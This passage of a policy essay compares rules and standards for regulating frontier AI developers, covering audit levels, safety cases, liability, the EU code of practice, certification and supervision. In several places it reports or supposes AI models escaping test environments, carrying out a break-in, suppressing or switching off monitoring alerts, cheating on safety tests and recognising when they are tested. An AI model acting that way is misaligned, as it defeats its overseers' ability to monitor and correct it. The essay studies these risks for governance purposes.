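A level 3 audit addresses most deliberate concealment. Auditors track how the company uses its computing power, so they would notice a large undisclosed training run. At level 4, auditors assume the company will cheat if it can, and some test samples of hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues have arms control in mind, and suggest that such audits could one day verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

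In January 2026, real audits were far from this. Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the best of current practice, which only some very recent assessments had reached. They thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026. Level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if companies and governments soon invested heavily in the methods. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million level 2 audit would cost 0.2% of revenue, so money is probably a smaller obstacle than getting access and finding enough qualified auditors.

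The level of an audit makes the biggest difference to whether it could come out badly for the developer. A level 1 audit can show that a model is dangerous when the developer doesn't know it, but is much less likely to do so when the developer knows and has decided not to disclose it.

Audits at any of the lower levels can also reach correct conclusions about what they examined that don't hold for the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen. The auditor may examine the company's safest model while a riskier one runs elsewhere. The company may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Parts that are safe alone may be dangerous in combination, as when a program breaks a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. And a company may protect its public product well but leave the model's weights on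 a poorly secured server.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why auditors need access to internal models, even though customers never use them. An audit of the public version of ChatGPT in June 2026 could have been entirely accurate without covering the experimental models that carried out the attack in July.

Their findings also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's management once or twice a year, review each major release or incident when it happened, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily. They would also state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse once those assumptions no longer held.

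A law that requires only an annual audit is a bright-line rule, and a developer could satisfy it with three weeks of level 1 testing. If the law also specified the level, it would fix what the developer must let the auditor see and for how long. The auditor would still choose which dangers to investigate and decide whether the safeguards worked. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to write their own tests and hide them from the company so that it can't prepare. An auditor that the company selects and pays may still avoid unwelcome findings, as most of those in Gujarat did.

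California has no such requirement yet. SB 813, signed in 2026, lets the state approve organizations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires a developer to hire a verifier or an auditor, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

### Safety cases

An auditor can confirm that a developer ran its tests without learning why the developer thinks those tests show that the model is safe. In a safety case, the developer has to explain this. It states a claim about safety, gives an argument for the claim, and supports each step with evidence. Here is a much simplified invented example:

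- Claim: offering the model on the company's website won't make it practical for an amateur to build a biological weapon.
- Argument: an amateur would need about 20 detailed answers from the model. A filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and the company closes an account after ten blocked requests. An account therefore yields about 0.1 useful answers before it closes. The amateur would need about 200 accounts, which is too many to open without the company noticing.
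- Evidence: the filter's test results, records of closed accounts, and a trial in which testers tried to open hundreds of accounts.

A reviewer might ask who wrote the requests in the filter's test. If a skilled attacker can disguise requests so that the filter blocks only 90% of them, each account yields about 1.1 useful answers, and the attacker needs only about 18 accounts. The claim would then probably fail, even though the developer reported its test accurately. The reviewer could also ask where the figure of 20 answers came from, or whether someone could steal the model and run it without the filter.

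A bright-line rule might have required the filter to block 99% of requests in an official test. The developer would have passed without anyone needing to ask about the number of accounts. The safety case exposes more of the reasoning, so a reviewer can challenge more of it. It can also address a danger that no existing test measures. But it takes a reviewer who knows how people disguise requests to notice that the 99% is doubtful.

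OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026. Its announcement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also described a required review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. How much evidence this gives the public will depend on whether anyone outside the company can read and reject the cases. Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, level 2 auditors would verify most or all parts of a developer's safety case, and level 3 auditors would directly check every part that mattered.

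Other industries have used safety cases for decades, and one failure is especially well documented. On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a very hot air duct. All 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and become a paperwork exercise. The people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they set out to document its safety rather than look for ways it could fail. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer, the Ministry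 of Defence, the impression that it had finished the job.

The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, the defense technology company QinetiQ. It was supposed to check the work but approved it without reading BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's own team then accepted the case, although nobody had seriously tried to prove it wrong. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to discourage people from starting with the conclusion that a system is safe.

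An open standard such as "acceptably safe" can fail in the same way. If the reviewer accepts any safety case the developer submits, the standard requires only what the developer was already willing to do. The reviewer's approval is also no evidence that the model is safe, because the reviewer would have approved a dangerous model too.

A useful reviewer therefore has to be able to say no. The reviewer needs enough expertise to find the weak step in an argument, enough access to test it, and the legal power to delay a release or at least publish an objection that the developer can't suppress. A regulator with the power but not the expertise may approve everything for fear of being wrong, or reject everything it doesn't understand. Northern Rock's supervisors had a broad standard and the authority to apply it, but did not examine the bank closely enough to use either.

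### Does liability discourage developers from looking?

Lawsuits can produce excellent evidence because they concern a harm that has happened, each side has a strong reason to attack the other's account, and a court can order a company to hand over its internal records. But the evidence usually arrives after somebody has been hurt.

Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating the risks of their models and from disclosing what they find. If a company discovers a danger and releases the model anyway, anyone it injures can use what the company knew as evidence against it, while a company that never looked can say that it didn't know. This is a serious problem for AI because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks.

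A hypothetical developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a hidden flaw. A flawed model has a 20% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, so the expected harm is $20 million. The developer can spend $2 million on an investigation that is certain to find the flaw if it exists. Fixing the flaw would cost $150 million, mostly in lost time.

If the developer investigates and finds the flaw, it will pay for the fix, because if it ignored a known danger, it would certainly lose in court and owe $200 million on average. Investigating would therefore cost an expected $17 million, which is $2 million for the search plus a 10% chance of paying $150 million for the fix. If the developer doesn't investigate, injured people will have little proof of carelessness. Suppose they would win only 30% of the time. The developer's expected liability is then $6 million, so it doesn't investigate,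 even though investigating would prevent $20 million in expected harm for $17 million.

The result depends on the fix being expensive. If the fix cost less than $40 million, the developer would investigate without further pressure. Liability is therefore likely to discourage developers mainly from looking for the problems that are hardest to solve, such as a model that hides its intentions from its developer, rather than those a new filter could handle.

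Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best basis for lawsuits and would make some of them easier to win. If a model did something closely resembling a crime, an injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless. That should reduce the advantage developers gain from ignorance, since the person would need fewer of the developer's records. But he doubts that any change to liability law could fully solve the problem. He concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to make sure developers investigate properly before harm occurs.

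One reply to the worry about ignorance is that courts can treat a failure to look as negligent in itself. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about a worker made ill by asbestos, a federal appeals court held that manufacturers must have an expert's knowledge of their products and must test them. In the example above, the developer would investigate if it expected to lose at least 85% of the cases in which it had not looked. That rate would be hard to reach for a new technology, because the injured person has to show what a reasonable investigation would have involved and that it would have found the flaw.

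The other reply is that a bright-line rule can require the investigation. A fine of more than $11 million for skipping it would change the developer's choice in the example, but SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would not. Even with a large enough fine, a developer that doesn't want to find anything can comply with a brief, unimaginative search, which is why Ramakrishnan wants outsiders to supervise the search.

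California's lawsuit against OpenAI supports both sides of this argument. As Boone reported, Bonta used the company's own publications against it, including its discovery that AI agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Another developer's lawyers might reasonably conclude that it should publish less. Yet the investigation also uncovered dozens of incidents that OpenAI had allegedly not disclosed, and Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public. Because staying silent about a known problem is also legally risky, a developer that cares only about lawsuits may be safest if it never discovers the problem.

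### What each form makes a developer reveal

| Legal requirement | What the developer has to reveal | Who checks it | Skill the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: publish a document or report an incident | Listed facts, and summaries in its own words | A regulator, journalists or a watchdog group | Careful reading, to see whether an item is missing; technical expertise, to see whether it is true |
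| Rule: pass a named test | A score | A regulator or testing laboratory | Enough to repeat the test and confirm which model took it |
| Rule: undergo an audit at a stated level | Internal records and access to models, depending on the level | An independent evaluator | Expertise in AI, security and how companies make decisions |
| Standard: show before release that the model is acceptably safe | Its reasoning, its assumptions and the evidence for each | A regulator or evaluator able to reject the argument | Enough to find a flaw that the developer missed or hid |
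| Standard: take reasonable care, or pay for the harm | Whatever records a court orders it to produce | The injured person's lawyers and experts, then a judge or jury | Enough to judge competing experts after the event |

Rules are better at making a developer disclose facts on time, including facts it would prefer to keep private. A small state office can enforce a reporting deadline, and an untrained outsider can notice when a risk tier is missing. Standards are better at making a developer explain why those facts show that its model is safe. They can also cover dangers that nobody thought to list, such as a model that attacks another company to cheat on its own safety test.

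The quality of the evidence from an open standard depends on the skill of the person who examines it. Few people can find the weak step in a frontier developer's argument, and many of them already work for the developers. A government that adopts an open standard before it has such reviewers may get longer documents than a checklist would have produced, but no better idea of whether the model is safe.

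## How can a law combine the two?

An open standard works badly without skilled reviewers, but Schuett and colleagues would still start with one and have governments build expertise at the same time. Their plan is one of several ways to combine rules and standards in a single law. The designs differ in who supplies the details, who checks the developer's work, what happens if the developer falls short, and how the developer can comply cheaply.

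### Open duties first, fixed rules later

Under this plan, the law would at first give developers a general duty, such as keeping the risks of their models at an acceptable level. Each developer would choose its own methods and defend them to a regulator, perhaps in a safety case before it deployed a new system. Officials could demand internal information and might work permanently in the developers' offices. Independent evaluators would test the models and check whether each developer had followed its own policies. If the regulator found a developer's methods inadequate, it could order changes.

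Reporting duties could be rules from the start. Most other requirements would become rules later, as good practices emerged and the regulator gained experience. Until then, Schuett and colleagues would keep even voluntary technical standards fairly general.

The plan depends on seven assumptions, and four of them still look right in December 2026. The dangers are poorly understood and still changing, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Safety practices are immature. Developers are best placed to improve them, because they employ many of the leading researchers and have full access to the models. Developers also have commercial reasons to spend too little on safety. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years.

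Schuett and colleagues also assume that frontier developers can handle legal uncertainty. Developers can certainly afford it, but a vague duty might still lead them to take more risk than society would want, as the firm facing a very uncertain limit did in the earlier worked example.

The last two assumptions are that regulators have limited expertise and that they are still better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The second is easy to believe when the gaps are obvious, such as a safety case that never mentions stolen weights. It is more doubtful in close cases, where a reviewer has to find the flaw in an argument written by people with more time and information.

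Regulators have built limited capacity. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, has more than 140 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that over 40 of them work in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The safety unit still had only about 40 people that autumn, according to a New York Times article summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

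The EU had created legal power but was struggling to hire, whereas Britain had built expertise without such power. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, began with £100 million, more than double the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Britain had no law regulating frontier development when Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, proposed one based on broad duties of safety, cybersecurity and transparency. They noted a disagreement over whether the institute should enforce such a law, since that could spoil its cooperation with the companies.

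A developer could take advantage of a weak regulator by being the first to interpret the duty. If officials are too busy to object, the developer's practices become normal, and officials will probably copy them when they later write the rules. The developer would then already comply with those rules.

Schuett and colleagues would accept more rules from the start if adequate safety measures already existed and lawmakers could describe them, if people outside the companies could innovate equally well, or if legal certainty were a central goal. A shortage of reviewers seems like another good reason to start with more rules, at least for requirements an ordinary inspector could check.

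### An open duty and a voluntary code

The EU already has a version of this design, in which the voluntary Code of Practice adds detail to the AI Act's open duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts wrote the code in a process open to many interested groups, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, confirmed that it was adequate.

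A provider that signs the code may use it to demonstrate compliance with the act. The European Commission then focuses on checking whether the provider follows the code, according to its *General FAQ*. A provider that opts out of one chapter loses this benefit for the duties that chapter covers.

A developer that doesn't sign the code must still meet the duties in the act, show that it has other adequate means of doing so, and report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission also expects it to explain why those measures are enough, and suggests a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code, so the code is the benchmark even for companies that reject it. For example, if the code called for an outside evaluation and the developer used only its own staff, it would have to explain why that was just as good. The AI Office may also request information and access to models more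 often from such a developer, because it knows less about how the developer works.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, a far more serious threat than California's $1 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

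The most obvious weakness is that a signatory could comply by setting loose criteria for acceptable risk and following them, unless the AI Office challenged the criteria. Signatories can also leave at any time. The AI Office reviews the code at least every two years, but an updated version needs new signatures, so a developer can refuse a stricter one and accept the closer scrutiny that non-signatories face. This gives signatories some bargaining power over each revision.

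Another gap is that the act generally exempts testing before a model's release. According to the article that Uuk summarizes, this made enforcement uncertain in the case of the Hugging Face break-in. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post.

### Certification in exchange for protection

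In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes a reward instead of an obligation. A government commission would license several private organizations, and each would write its own safety requirements for developers. A developer could choose one of these organizations, pass an annual audit and receive a certificate. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of its model could not sue the developer for damages under ordinary liability law.

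Ball includes several safeguards:

- A developer loses its protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
- The protection doesn't cover harm that a developer's own systems cause during internal use. An escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in would remain open to lawsuits.
- The certifier can withdraw a developer's protection if the developer stops complying.
- The commission can revoke the license of a negligent certifier, which ends the protection of every developer it certified.
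- Certifiers might have to limit how many of their staff come from the industry, or make staff sell their shares in AI companies.

Ball wants certifiers to compete because he thinks competition would make oversight cheaper and more inventive. The main objection is that they would also compete on leniency. He expects the threat of license revocation to prevent this, since a developer that chose a lax certifier could lose its protection if another client's disaster led to the certifier's license being revoked.

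Whether that works depends on the numbers. Suppose a strict certifier costs a developer $40 million a year, a lax one costs $10 million, and losing protection would cost the developer $500 million. The lax certifier saves $30 million a year, so it is the better choice unless it adds more than six percentage points to the yearly chance of losing protection. The threat of revoking a certifier's license also becomes less believable as the certifier grows. If one organization had certified three of the five leading developers, revoking its license would expose all three to lawsuits, and the commission might look for a reason not to. A developer could therefore be fairly safe with a lax certifier if its largest competitors used the same one.

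ARI argues that no independent market for this kind of checking exists yet, so the government should do the work at first and gradually hand it over to organizations it has approved. It also opposes giving developers any protection from state liability law in return for complying with a federal regime.

Ball would also accept a weaker form of protection, a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which an injured person could overturn with evidence. Since the injured person already has to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case, the presumption adds little unless the statute also requires stronger proof than usual or early dismissal of claims that lack specific evidence. If the statute leaves this unsettled, courts will decide how much protection the presumption gives.

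Suppose misuse of a certified developer's model will cause an expected $100 million in harm a year, and a safeguard that the certifier doesn't require would prevent all of it.

| Protection | Victims' chance of winning | Developer's expected payment | Most it would spend on the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | $40 million | $40 million |
| Presumption, with stronger proof required | 15% | $15 million | $15 million |
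| Full safe harbor | 0% | $0 | $0 |

If the safeguard costs $10 million, a developer has a financial reason to buy it under the presumption but not under a full safe harbor. The presumption also gives victims a better chance of obtaining the company's records through a lawsuit. But it is worth less to the developer, $25 million a year in this example instead of $40 million, and Ball acknowledges that some companies might therefore decline to join. Their absence would matter little if the certifier's requirements are weak.

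### Officials with access and discretion

Banking supervisors read internal documents and question employees rather than waiting for an annual report or a lawsuit, and they can tell a bank to change a practice that worries them. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* applies the same approach to AI. It starts from a bright-line rule that nobody may train a model above a compute threshold without accepting supervision. What happens after that depends mostly on officials' judgment.

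The supervisors would receive regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results, and could ask for more or observe internal meetings. At first they might mainly spread good practices between companies. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require modifications or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's license. They could also examine models that only the company's staff use, which a test before public release would miss.

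In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only if it could achieve a goal that no other approach can, and if that goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. The need for discretion is fairly convincing, since nobody can list the dangers in advance, but whether supervision could succeed depends heavily on staffing.

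In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. If the EU's code covers 5 to 15 providers, as its drafters expected, a safety unit of 40 has about three to eight people for each provider.

A developer can take advantage of supervision by being pleasant to supervisors and selective about what it shows them. Supervisors can't read everything, so they rely on the company to organize what they see, and Wills notes that cooperative companies can expect lighter treatment. The company can also offer supervisors jobs with much higher salaries. Supervisors may become too deferential even if no one is dishonest. They can also make arbitrary demands or block useful products, and a developer may struggle to know how to comply. The confidential information supervisors hold would also attract hackers.

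### Tests that developers can't prepare for

Under supervision, the regulator's questions are hard to predict, and a law can make the questions in a formal test hard to predict too. The regulator can keep them secret, so that the developer can't train on them. It can replace them often, which limits the damage if they leak and lets the regulator respond to new dangers. It can also wait until it has seen the model to choose which abilities to test, which makes it risky for the developer to neglect any of them.

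The developer in the earlier example trained its model to refuse a published list of requests for help with weapons, but the model refused only 91% of similar requests. If the regulator instead drew 200 secret requests from a large collection and required the model to refuse 99% of them, that model would almost certainly fail. Training it to refuse the whole class of requests would be the only reliable way to pass.

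Chance also matters more than with a published test. A model that refuses 99.5% of such requests would fail a random draw of 200 about 8% of the time, even though it is better than the law requires. A model that refuses only 98.5% would pass about 42% of the time. With 2,000 requests, the better model would fail only about 0.2% of the time. A developer that loses a month of sales to an unlucky draw can reasonably complain, so a secret test should be long or allow a second draw.

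Secrecy has other drawbacks. A developer can't plan a release around a test it hasn't seen, and can't easily show that a question was mistaken. Banks made similar complaints about the Federal Reserve's stress test. Officials who choose the subject for each company could also give a harder test to a company they dislike, and nobody outside would know.

A regulator could reduce these problems by publishing the subjects, the scoring method and the pass mark in advance, and by releasing old questions once it has replaced them. An independent panel with access to the questions could hear appeals. Developers would then know what the law required of their models without knowing the exact questions.

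However, secret questions may not stay secret. If the regulator sends them to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them and use them for training. The regulator would have to run the test on machines it controlled, or never use a question twice. Secrecy also doesn't help if the model can tell that it is being tested. In that case, officials would need something closer to the road tests that caught Volkswagen, such as examining records of the model's behavior in real use.

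### One way to divide a law

A law could apply to any company spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would use fixed rules where an inspector can easily check the facts, and a standard for the question that nobody yet knows how to reduce to a number.

| Subject | Form | What the developer must do | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Rule | Report stolen weights or an escape from a test environment within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt | A fine for each day of delay |
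| Access | Rule | Give the regulator and an evaluator it assigns 30 days with each new frontier model before release, and access to models used only by staff | No release until the 30 days are complete |
| Records | Rule | Keep all safety test results and monitoring logs for five years | A fine, and the regulator may assume that a missing result was bad |
| Safeguards | Standard | Show in a safety case that the safeguards are adequate for the model's dangers | The regulator can order changes or delay the release, and the developer can appeal to a court |

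The regulator could update the deadlines, the list of incidents and the spending threshold after 60 days of public comment. In an emergency it could change them immediately, but the change would expire after six months. It could also issue guidance on what counts as adequate, and turn part of the standard into a rule once it had enough evidence.

Suppose a model escapes from its test environment and reaches the internet but does no damage. The developer reports this within 72 hours and argues in a revised safety case that better monitoring will prevent another escape. The assigned evaluator finds that the model can switch off the monitoring alerts, so the regulator delays the release until the developer isolates its test machines. After two other companies report similar escapes, the regulator proposes a rule that tests of dangerous abilities must run on machines with no internet connection.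 Once the rule takes effect, an inspector can determine compliance by checking for a connection. But compliance would not by itself prove that a developer's safeguards were adequate, so the developer would still have to address other ways a model could escape.

Developers would object most to the power to delay a release. Under the main proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI, no agency could stop a model on its own judgment, but this law would let the regulator do so under the "adequate" standard. Developers would also dislike the 30-day wait and the lack of any protection from lawsuits, especially since injured people could use the incident reports as evidence. A deadline for the regulator's decision and a quick appeal would address some of these objections, though an overworked regulator might then run out of time and let a dangerous model through.

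Most small firms would be exempt, but they might not trust the exemption to last, because the regulator could lower the spending threshold after only 60 days of comment. A company just above the threshold would have to write a safety case that reviewers would probably compare with those of much richer rivals. Small firms that build products on frontier models would also have to wait for each new model.

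Safety advocates would worry that the developer writes the first account of what is adequate, and that an understaffed regulator would accept it. ARI wants the government to set mandatory standards and require every frontier model to pass a substantive evaluation with public results. It also calls for a "rules-based approach" to restricting dangerous models, so developers aren't the only ones who want clearer law.

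Advocates would have another reason to distrust the power to update. A regulator friendly to the industry could use it to extend the 72-hour deadline to several weeks or raise the spending threshold until it covered hardly any developers. The legislature could prevent this by letting the regulator tighten the fixed rules but not loosen them. Developers would then complain, with some justification, that only a new statute could remove a rule that had stopped being useful.
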